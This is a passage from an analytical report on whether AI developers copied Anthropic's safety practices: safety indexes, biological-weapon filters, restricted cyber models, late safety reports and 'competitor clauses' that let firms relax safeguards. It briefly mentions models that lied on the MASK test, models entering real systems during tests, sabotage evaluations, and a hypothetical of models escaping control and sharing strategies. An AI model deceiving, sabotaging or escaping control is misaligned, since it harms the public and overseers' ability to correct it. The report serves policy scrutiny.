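Some of the movement comes from the reviewers. Six took part in summer 2025 and seven in summer 2026, and only four people served on both panels. If the newcomers were stricter, they would lower every company's score and change the gaps between companies less than the scores themselves, but if they cared about different things, they could change the gaps too. DeepSeek's score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back down to 0.47 in a year, without the company publishing a framework at any point, which suggests how much noise there may be. Both swings are larger than any of the changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

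The institute also increased the number of indicators, the subjects on which it gathers evidence, from 33 to 37, and two of the new ones cover serious incidents and military use. Reviewers faulted xAI because people had used Grok to produce sexual images of real people, including minors, so part of xAI's fall may reflect the new indicator on incidents as well as worse conduct. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey, which counts against a company's openness. On military use, reviewers explicitly criticised only Anthropic, which may have held down the leader's score and made its rivals appear to catch up. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators, so nobody outside the panel can remove the new ones and recalculate the grades.

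The reviewers and the institute also hold strong views about AI policy. The summer 2026 panel included Sneha Revanur, whose organisation campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Reviewers who distrust voluntary policies might mark down every company's policies, which would not explain why Anthropic comes first, but they might also favour a company whose public positions are closer to their own.

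The index is only a partly independent check on SaferAI's study, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, although its own reviewers decided the grades. Both assessments also miss some of the most important safety work. The institute said it could not assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, since they rarely disclose it.

### Practices outside the frameworks

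The index also records a few specific practices, which are easier to trace than an average grade. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with the only trials with human participants on whether a model could help people cause biological harm. Competitors did not take up the practice, and by summer 2026 the reviewers found no such trial for any of the flagship models they graded, including Anthropic's.

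Some of Anthropic's cheaper practices had not spread far either. In summer 2026 it was the only company that published both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a full description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI published only the description, and xAI only some of its system prompts. The other six companies in the index published neither. These documents cost little to release, although a company may want to keep them from competitors.

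Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found rivals moving away from Anthropic on openness more generally. It scored six companies in 2023, 2024 and 2025 on how much they disclosed. Anthropic rose from fifth place to second, while Meta fell from first to fifth and OpenAI from second to sixth. Anthropic's rise alone does not account for their fall, because Meta and OpenAI ended up behind all four of the other companies. However, a ranking can exaggerate small differences.

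Anthropic followed OpenAI on whistleblowing. In summer 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy for employees who report wrongdoing, and it did so after the press revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to match it. By June 2026 Anthropic had published its own policy, but the other three had not.

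## Did costly safeguards spread as well as documents?

Writing a safety framework mostly takes managers' time. Carrying it out can be a much greater burden, because safeguards use computing power, block some harmless questions and sometimes delay a launch. A rival that accepts this burden when no law requires it may be following the leader's example, but it may also be responding to its own test results or to advice that both companies received.

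The best test is the ASL-3 protection against biological weapons, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced similar safeguards the same year and published their reasons, so we can compare when each company acted with what it knew about its own models.

### How the filters work and what they cost

To build the classifiers that filter Claude's inputs and outputs under ASL-3, Anthropic sorted possible uses of its models into three groups: prohibited uses, nearly dangerous uses it might permit, and clearly harmless uses. It generated artificial questions and answers for each group, then trained language models to block the prohibited ones and let the others through. If someone later finds a jailbreak, Anthropic uses another model to write many variations on it and trains a filter to block similar attempts, aiming to do so within days or weeks.

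The filters run alongside the main model, so they add to the cost of each conversation they check. In their January 2025 paper on the method, Anthropic's researchers put the extra computing at 23.7%. For the version that protects Claude Opus 4, the company said only that the extra computing was moderate. The filters also affect users when they mistake legitimate questions for dangerous ones. Anthropic said these mistakes were much rarer than in its research version, but it considered some inevitable.

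OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a slower reasoning model that examines only the conversations that do. Using the slower model on only those conversations probably saves some computing. It judges whether an answer would help with a weapon, would give real help with research that someone could misuse, or contains only general science. The system covers all use of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user.

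OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples. The model caught about 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. The figures would be different for ordinary conversations, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen to catch more dangerous content even if that sometimes meant blocking safe uses.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) similarly reports that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and scored 9.9 percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while staying safe. The biological safeguards may account for only part of that difference, because Google DeepMind also trained the model to avoid many other kinds of harmful content.

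### Who had them first

| Date in 2025 | Model | What the developer concluded about biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | Below the threshold, but close to it |
| May | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 |
| July 17 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | No definitive evidence, but treated as above the threshold |
| August 1 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached an early warning level, with more tests needed |

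OpenAI was already blocking risky answers about biology five weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3. When it released o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) judged that neither model reached its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Its framework did not yet require the full safeguards, but the company had added some anyway. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes a monitor that detects dangerous requests and instructs the model to withhold advice. In simulated tests, the monitor stopped 98.7% of risky prompts, but the tests did not cover people who reword a blocked request and try again.

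This sequence weakens one of Anthropic's claims about its influence. In its February 2026 review of the RSP, Anthropic noted that some companies had adopted classifiers similar to its own against biological weapons, and listed this among the policy's successes. It did not name the companies. OpenAI added its first monitor before ASL-3 launched, so it cannot have been responding to that launch.

OpenAI could still have learned from what Anthropic had published. The RSP had described ASL-3 in some detail since 2023, and the paper on the classifiers came out about three months before o3. OpenAI says its safeguards for ChatGPT Agent built on more than a year of work on biological and chemical risks, so the work began before the paper came out but probably after the RSP did.

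### What the companies' own tests explain

OpenAI had its own reasons to build a monitor. It reported in its *Deep Research System Card* (February 25, 2025) that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. It repeated the warning in April and said it was therefore investing more in safeguards.

In June OpenAI announced that it expected its next models to reach the High threshold. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) noted that Anthropic had taken new precautions the month before. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) attributes the safeguards to the company's own forecasts and says that OpenAI did not want to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It does not mention Anthropic, though companies rarely credit a competitor for their decisions.

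ChatGPT Agent followed in July and was the first product that OpenAI rated High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). But its test results were mostly similar to those of earlier models. It did no better than they did on 350 questions about virology. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested it for OpenAI, found it roughly level with o3 on tasks that did not involve combining many sources. It did better on ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, answering four correctly against an average of 1.5 for o3. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the newer model. The AI Lab Watch blog post *ChatGPT Agent* also judged that the product performed much like o3.

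OpenAI argued that several small improvements could together carry a model across the threshold. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent had crossed it, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. In April, OpenAI had been similarly unsure about o3 but had rated it below the threshold. Between the two decisions, Anthropic had publicly activated ASL-3 for a model that it could not show was below its own threshold. That may have made it harder for OpenAI to rate a borderline model below the threshold. However, SecureBio thought that ChatGPT Agent's skill at finding and combining sources would be particularly useful to an attacker, which could reasonably explain the change of rating without any influence from Anthropic. In August, OpenAI reported that it had applied the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

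Google DeepMind's tests better explain when it added safeguards. Deep Think was so much more capable than earlier Gemini models that the company ran its full set of tests. The model beat its predecessors on every biology and chemistry benchmark the company reported. Eight internal and seven outside experts then examined particular attack scenarios and estimated that the model gave substantially more help than web searches at some stages of an attack. Outside testers found mistakes that only an expert would notice, so Google DeepMind could not say whether the model had reached the company's threshold. It added safeguards anyway, following principles from a paper it had published in April, the month before ASL-3.

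All three companies thus treated an unclear result as a reason to act. Anthropic's RSP required this, and its example may have encouraged the other two to do the same. That would be a more valuable kind of influence than getting them to copy a filter. But each company also had inconclusive results of its own, so the other two may have acted without Anthropic's example.

The companies also had some of the same advisers. SecureBio advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google DeepMind used one of SecureBio's tests. Anthropic consulted a wider group of experts at a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong. These connections could explain why all three concluded that an attacker would need help over a long period and built systems to catch repeated attempts.

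Some safeguards that OpenAI added later look more like Anthropic's. By July OpenAI was offering rewards for finding universal jailbreaks and had a procedure for fixing them quickly, both of which were part of Anthropic's ASL-3. It was also building a third ASL-3 measure, exemptions for vetted organisations. But rewards for finding faults are common in computer security, so OpenAI could have adopted them without Anthropic's example.

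The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that xAI had no procedure connecting dangerous test results to decisions about releasing a model. So whatever filters xAI uses, its policy lacks the link that led the other three companies to act. The institute's findings on Meta are more favourable, since Meta offers rewards to people who find faults that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the findings do not establish whether or when Meta began to filter biological content.

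On this evidence, Anthropic probably had little effect on whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind built filters. It may have had more effect on how early the two companies used them and what they added. No law required such filters at the time, although the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, the same month Deep Think and GPT-5 launched.

### Restricting models that can hack

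Anthropic gave up sales in 2026 by offering its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected customers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including flaws in virtually every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run.

OpenAI had been less cautious that February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, examined this decision. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards to keep such a model from acting on its own against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI acknowledged its measures might not seem to meet this requirement. It called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied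 only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, was among those who thought the wording was clear.

OpenAI's later Sol model came with restrictions, but the US government had already intervened by then. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that Mythos lacked. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to Sol. Sol's restrictions are therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would have followed Anthropic voluntarily. A restriction that OpenAI had announced before the government acted would be much better evidence.

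Giving vetted customers more access was also an established idea by 2026. OpenAI had announced such a programme for biology a year before Fable 5. Approved organisations working on biodefence or medicine would get detailed answers about research that others could misuse, but the model would still refuse to help with weapons. Such programmes cost a developer less than withholding a model completely, because it can still sell the model to approved customers.

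### Accidents, and testing each other's models

Disclosing an accident can damage a company's reputation and invite regulation. In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that their models had entered real systems during tests. The fact that one developer disclosed after another is weak evidence that the first influenced the second, because a company may have little choice once an affected business, an outside tester or a journalist knows what happened. A written duty to report dangers is better evidence, because a company accepts it before knowing how embarrassing the first report will be.

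In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they must notify an outside authority when tests show that a model exceeds the level of risk they consider unacceptable. OpenAI had no written policy requiring this, which leaves it free to decide case by case. Google DeepMind made no firm promise but said it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses a serious danger to the public that its safeguards do not address, subject to confidentiality.

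In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took the unusual step of evaluating each other's models. Each let a competitor that could profit from its weaknesses look for them. Because the companies agreed to this jointly, the exercise is better evidence of cooperation than of one following the other. Only two developers took part, so the rest of the industry did not face the same pressure.

OpenAI may now be the company to copy on outside testing more generally. The Future of Life Institute ranked it above Anthropic for risk assessment in 2026, partly because it works with a wider variety of outside testers. OpenAI told the institute that it gives some testers a version of the model without trained refusals and lets them see the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind said it switches off the filters relevant to each tester's field. This access is a bigger concession from a company than an ordinary account,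 because the tester can see what the model would do if its protections failed.

But OpenAI also reported that its outside safety tests finished only after many of its own teams had begun using the model. Those tests can still change what the public receives, but they come too late to prevent an accident inside the company.

### Late and missing safety reports

A company that has already tested a model can publish the results with little extra work, but developers have repeatedly released models before their safety reports were ready. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its usual summary of a model's abilities and risks. Google first said on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and would publish the information later, but a week later it still had not published the card.

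OpenAI had made a similar choice a few weeks earlier, releasing its Deep Research model before publishing the system card. In that card, OpenAI warned that its models were close to helping novices with biological threats. The company took the danger seriously enough to investigate it, but customers had been using the product for several weeks before outsiders could read the findings.

Google's card for Deep Think that August was much fuller, with 20 pages of results and reasons, but the improvement did not last. Gallagher reports that in February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said that its tests of the older model still applied, then added that it had run further safety tests, which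 it did not publish. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model.

xAI had a numerical limit and still released a model that exceeded it. The company's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher thought the danger of losing control was, if anything, greater for models that carry out tasks. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

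These cases are evidence against a strong race to the top. By 2025 all three companies had published a framework or a draft of one and could see what their competitors disclosed, yet they still launched products before the paperwork was ready. But the cases do not show that Anthropic's example made disclosure worse, since the simplest explanation is that each company was in a hurry to release its product.

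### Protecting model weights

ASL-3 also required stronger security for model weights, but there is less evidence that rivals followed Anthropic in this. Google DeepMind said its security for Deep Think already met SL2, the second of RAND's five levels. Its framework required no more than that at this threshold, so the company did not have to improve its security before releasing the model. OpenAI has described using access controls, limits on data leaving its systems and a programme to detect insider threats. But *ChatGPT Agent* noted that OpenAI did not say whether it had met its own security standard for High models, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

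*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* provides earlier evidence on 16 companies that made safety commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. On each question, a company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised.

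The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. But the average was only 17% on the three questions about securing model weights, which covered cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting which staff could reach the weights. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points on those questions, and the other 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

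The researchers measured disclosure, and the companies had not promised to publish details of their security, so some may have had good security that they did not disclose. Some of the 16 companies also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. But Meta, which develops frontier models, also scored zero.

Fifteen months after Anthropic published its RSP, when the study's evidence ended, most of these companies had still not explained how they kept weights secure. The study ended before ASL-3 took effect, so it cannot show whether competitors improved their security afterwards. It also cannot separate Anthropic's influence from the government's, because the first of these commitments came before the RSP.

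### Safety staff and budgets

Spending figures would show more directly whether rivals had raised their investment, but the available numbers are poor. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, saying that its Safety Center had more than ten.

| Company | What the 2026 survey shows about safety staff |
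|---|---|
| Anthropic | Names several teams, including alignment, interpretability and safeguards; no number |
| OpenAI | Names two team leaders and eight teams or projects; no number |
| Google DeepMind | No number |
| Meta | Names teams for preparedness, alignment and security; no number |
| xAI | Did not return the survey; reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| Z.ai | More than ten technical staff |

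A headcount would still leave out computing power, which may be the largest expense in some kinds of safety research. It would also depend on what each company counted as safety work. Z.ai's team works on immediate protections such as blocking jailbreaks, while some teams at Anthropic and OpenAI study problems that may arise only in more capable models.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for alignment is a rare case of a safety promise with a reported result. By Arbel's account, the safety team received at most a tenth of what OpenAI had promised, so a competitor that matched the pledge would have spent far more than OpenAI did. Without comparable figures from Anthropic, nobody outside the companies can tell whether Anthropic's safety spending led OpenAI to spend more or allowed it to spend less.

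## Clauses that tie one company's safeguards to its rivals'

Some developers' frameworks include competitor clauses, which let or require a company to change its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. Most of these clauses allow the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

The reasoning behind these clauses depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be what people can do without AI, the models available in 2023, or the company's own previous model. A competitor's model is a more contentious baseline. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to this baseline in at least six of thirteen frameworks.

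Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote openly about adjusting their safeguards. Amazon said only that it would check whether its models provide help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other models. Microsoft compares its models with existing tools, including downloadable models. Meta's clause could have a larger effect than Amazon's or Microsoft's, because a model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". So an equally capable rival model could in principle keep Meta's model below the threshold.

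### From an emergency exception to a general one

| Date | Developer | What could lead it to relax | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | An "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
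| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Other relevant organisations do not adopt "similar protocols" | None stated |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Another developer releases a model with "High or Critical capability" without "comparable" safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, do not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |

Anthropic changed the purpose of its clause as well as its scope. In 2023 it wanted to be able to loosen its restrictions if AI would help stop someone else's reckless project. From October 2024, a competitor only had to be close to crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, for Anthropic to be able to loosen them. Anthropic argued that its contribution to the danger would then be small. This was a large exception to the pause commitment, which was still the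 first promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. That describes the 2024 clause well, but the 2023 clause was much narrower. It applied only in an extreme emergency, and a competitor's weaker safeguards alone would not have been one.

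### Did rivals copy the clause?

Neither OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, nor Google DeepMind's, in May 2024, contained a competitor clause. Both companies added one within about six months of Anthropic's broader version. If Anthropic's example led other companies to adopt safety frameworks, it may also have led them to include this exception.

The order of events is weak evidence of copying, as it was for the frameworks themselves. The wording is some evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Both companies considered the possibility that another developer would reach a threshold without matching safeguards, and both promised to be open about their response. But the two clauses share no unusual phrase, and OpenAI added conditions that Anthropic's clause lacked.

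Google DeepMind's clause looks more independent, although its staff knew of Anthropic's RSP. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) cites the policy in a footnote, along with OpenAI's and METR's work. Google DeepMind called AI safety a "global public good" and argued that some safeguards achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them, rather than describing a response to one careless rival. For AI that could fully automate AI research, it recommended very strong security but said the whole field would have to adopt it.

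The companies could also have found the idea elsewhere. Nuclear power and transport already used marginal risk, and researchers such as Kapoor and Bommasani had applied it to AI by 2024. A company's own lawyers and managers could also easily think of a clause that saves it money.

The evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic's clause is suggestive but inconclusive, and the evidence that Google DeepMind did is weaker. The evidence that these companies copied the structure of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is about as strong. Anyone who credits Anthropic with spreading that structure on such evidence should also accept that it may have helped to spread the clause.

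### What Google DeepMind changed in September 2025

Google DeepMind revised its clause seven months after introducing it, removing a general condition and adding more specific ones. Williams and colleagues report that the company removed the line making its adoption of the framework depend on others but kept some references to competitors. Stelling and colleagues describe the revision as weakening the company's promises, and warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

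| Subject | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the framework | "May depend" on whether others adopt similar protocols | No such condition |
| Lowering the recommended security | Possible if similar models are widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | Possible if similar public models have weaker security |
| Judging safeguards against misuse | Considers the likelihood and consequences of misuse | May also consider whether rivals' models are as capable and less protected |

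Under the earlier wording on security, Google DeepMind could point to similar models that had been available without demonstrably contributing to severe harm. The later wording only requires it to point to a rival's similar model that is less secure.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) also makes competitors' models a factor in the company's release decisions. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind considers the marginal risk of releasing its own model "likely low". The framework does not list this consideration for safeguards on models that could speed up AI research, although it allows comparisons of security for those models too.

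Williams and colleagues are therefore right that the line disappeared, but removing it did not make Google DeepMind's safeguards independent of its rivals'. The old condition put the whole framework in doubt without explaining when the company would use it. The new conditions are narrower, but staff can apply them to a particular release. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company published another version on April 17, 2026. That version, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, still says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

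### What a company would have to establish

The argument for these clauses has some force. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, a filter on Claude or ChatGPT may only send them to that rival. The company then pays for a filter that annoys some legitimate users and makes the world hardly any safer. OpenAI has similarly written that another developer's release could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. None of the frameworks mentions losing ground to competitors as a reason, but Williams and colleagues think companies may also have that in mind.

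Other industries rarely accept this reasoning. An airline could hardly persuade its regulator to allow less maintenance because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but one French principle requires the new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. The AI companies' argument fits biosecurity better. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

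Before relying on a competitor clause, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would establish any of this.

It is hard for a company to judge a rival's capabilities. Anthropic could not tell whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold, and a rival's published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. Companies could test each other's models to help with this, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but that requires the rival's cooperation.

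Safeguards are even harder to judge, because a company may keep some secret for security or commercial reasons. Outsiders who test a model may not notice protections its developer built in during training. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods, so a missing filter does not prove a model is unsafe.

A company that overestimates how capable a rival's model is, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, gets a reason to spend less on its own safeguards. Commercial pressure makes both mistakes more tempting.

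The company must also decide what counts as a meaningful increase in total risk and which safeguards it could relax without causing one. Both decisions depend on the kind of harm.

### When total risk stays the same, and when it grows

Total risk from deliberate misuse would stay the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using a second one. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely. An attacker may know only the most famous models, or lack the equipment to run one that has to be downloaded. Models also have different strengths, so two unprotected models can be more useful together than either alone.

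Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 80 of them know about a rival's unprotected model and can use it. If a better-known developer then drops its safeguards and the other 20 turn to its model, the number of people getting dangerous help rises from 80 to 100. The number would stay at 80 only if the other 20 could not use the second model either, and even then the first 80 might benefit from having both.

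Accidents depend more directly on how many people use a model. If a rival with 10 million users lets its model give dangerous health advice, and a company with 90 million users relaxes its safeguards to match, the number of people exposed rises from 10 million to 100 million. The total harm could be far greater, even though no model is less safe than the rival's already was.

The argument is weakest for models that escape human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Several escaped models might also exchange code or strategies, which would make them harder to contain.

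The argument for tying a company's safeguards to its rivals' works best for security against theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download an equally capable one. The EU's Code of Practice appears to let a company compare its model with downloadable ones when deciding how well to protect its weights. According to Williams and colleagues, it is less clear whether companies may use the same reasoning for their other safeguards.

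### How small increases add up

A company could judge every comparison with its rivals correctly and still contribute to a decline in standards. Suppose each new release, perhaps from a different company, accepts 10% more risk than the one before. Each company could truthfully say that it added only a little to the existing risk, but after five releases risk would be 61% higher than at the start, and after eight it would have more than doubled.

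The result depends on the moving baseline. If every release had to stay within 10% of the original level, the fifth could not exceed 110. Measuring marginal risk is therefore less of a problem against a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, than against a competitor's latest release. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, warned of "risk creep" in June 2025 and suggested that common practices might help.

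Standards could also fall suddenly if one developer abandons a safeguard and several others invoke their clauses at the same time. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this danger, because its clause would let it relax almost to the level of the least careful company but no lower. Anthropic's 2024 clause set no such minimum.

The law may discourage companies from using these clauses. A company that adds a safeguard and later removes it will struggle to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the harm. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who develops cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines. Each mine's operator could claim that the other mines would have caused the disease anyway, but some courts would hold all the operators liable. But a competitor clause may also weaken California's SB 53, because a company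 that lowers its safeguards under a clause in its framework may still be following that framework.

Anthropic replaced its 2024 clause and dropped its pause commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy allows the company to go ahead when AI is creating high risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that its own models add relatively little. Anthropic must then report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much this influenced its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. These rules make the reasoning easier to check, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic may accept.

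### Matching a rival's better safeguards

A company that relaxes its safeguards when its rivals relax theirs may also strengthen them when its rivals do. In the earlier model of a rival's choice, m is positive in both cases, so the same relationship between competitors can produce a race to the top or a race to the bottom.

In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic added a clause on matching competitors' better safeguards, which it calls "general upleveling". The clause applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly better than its own does, and could match it at similar or lower cost or effort. Anthropic then promises "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but says it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

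Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, has the same wording. It was apparently still current in mid-November, when Zinner found nothing dated after August on Anthropic's policy page (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

Anthropic's clause on matching competitors' better safeguards is useful mainly for safeguards that are cheap and visible. Anthropic can ignore a better safeguard that would cost it more than it cost the competitor, and it may never learn about one that the competitor keeps secret. Expensive safeguards, which already spread most slowly, gain the least from this clause. They are also the most tempting to drop under a clause that lets a company match its rivals' weaker safeguards.

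Two other commitments in the same appendix are stricter, because they require Anthropic to delay its models if necessary. Under the first, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a "highly capable" model, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under the second, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic must match their overall safety. If even one of them could not, this commitment would not apply.

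Both commitments depend on a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic did not say which models or when they would arrive, so outsiders cannot tell whether either commitment is close to taking effect. Upward matching does not depend on the threshold and already applies.

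A board risk committee offers a possible test of the clause. SaferAI scored OpenAI far above Anthropic for having one, and a committee should cost Anthropic no more than it cost OpenAI. Version 3.4 of the RSP lists eight governance measures, but not a board risk committee. Anthropic could reply that a committee is not a "risk mitigation" in the sense of the clause, or that the Long-Term Benefit Trust serves the same purpose. Under the policy, Anthropic itself decides whether a rival's safeguard is better than its own.

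## What happened when the leader dropped its pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to pause if its safeguards were not ready. If Anthropic's example had been keeping its rivals' promises strong, those promises should have weakened afterwards. California's SB 53 already required large developers to have a safety framework, so rivals could not withdraw theirs, but they could weaken the promises in them.

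### What version 3.0 changed

In the first RSP, Anthropic explicitly committed to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once scolded a critic for missing this passage, which he said was in big bold type on the second page. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

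Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, compared the new policy with the old one. These are the main differences they found:

| Subject | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause development and deployment | No general promise; delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
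| Future safety levels | Set out two levels ahead | Safeguards specified only for the next level of capability |
| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, with a written safety case required at the lower one | One threshold, with a safety case recommended to the industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed without explanation |
| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | Regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

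Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had, and it promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. It made a bigger change to its starting point for future safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if competitors raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

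The change to the AI research thresholds was the first to matter. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to produce a safety case once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

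Anthropic offered two new kinds of publication to make up for some of what it had dropped. One is the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. The report must estimate the risk that remains after the company's safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine it only if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

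The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of goals with target dates. The goals have included "moonshot" research projects on security and a central record of all critical AI development, which would be searched by AI for signs of trouble. Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Later that month it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. In May it redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The latest known version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July 8, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has cut something from a public Risk Report. It also reduces the number of employees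 entitled to read the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

Version 3.4 keeps the passage on pausing that Anthropic added in April. In it, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its commitments do not cover, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

### Why Anthropic gave up on pausing alone

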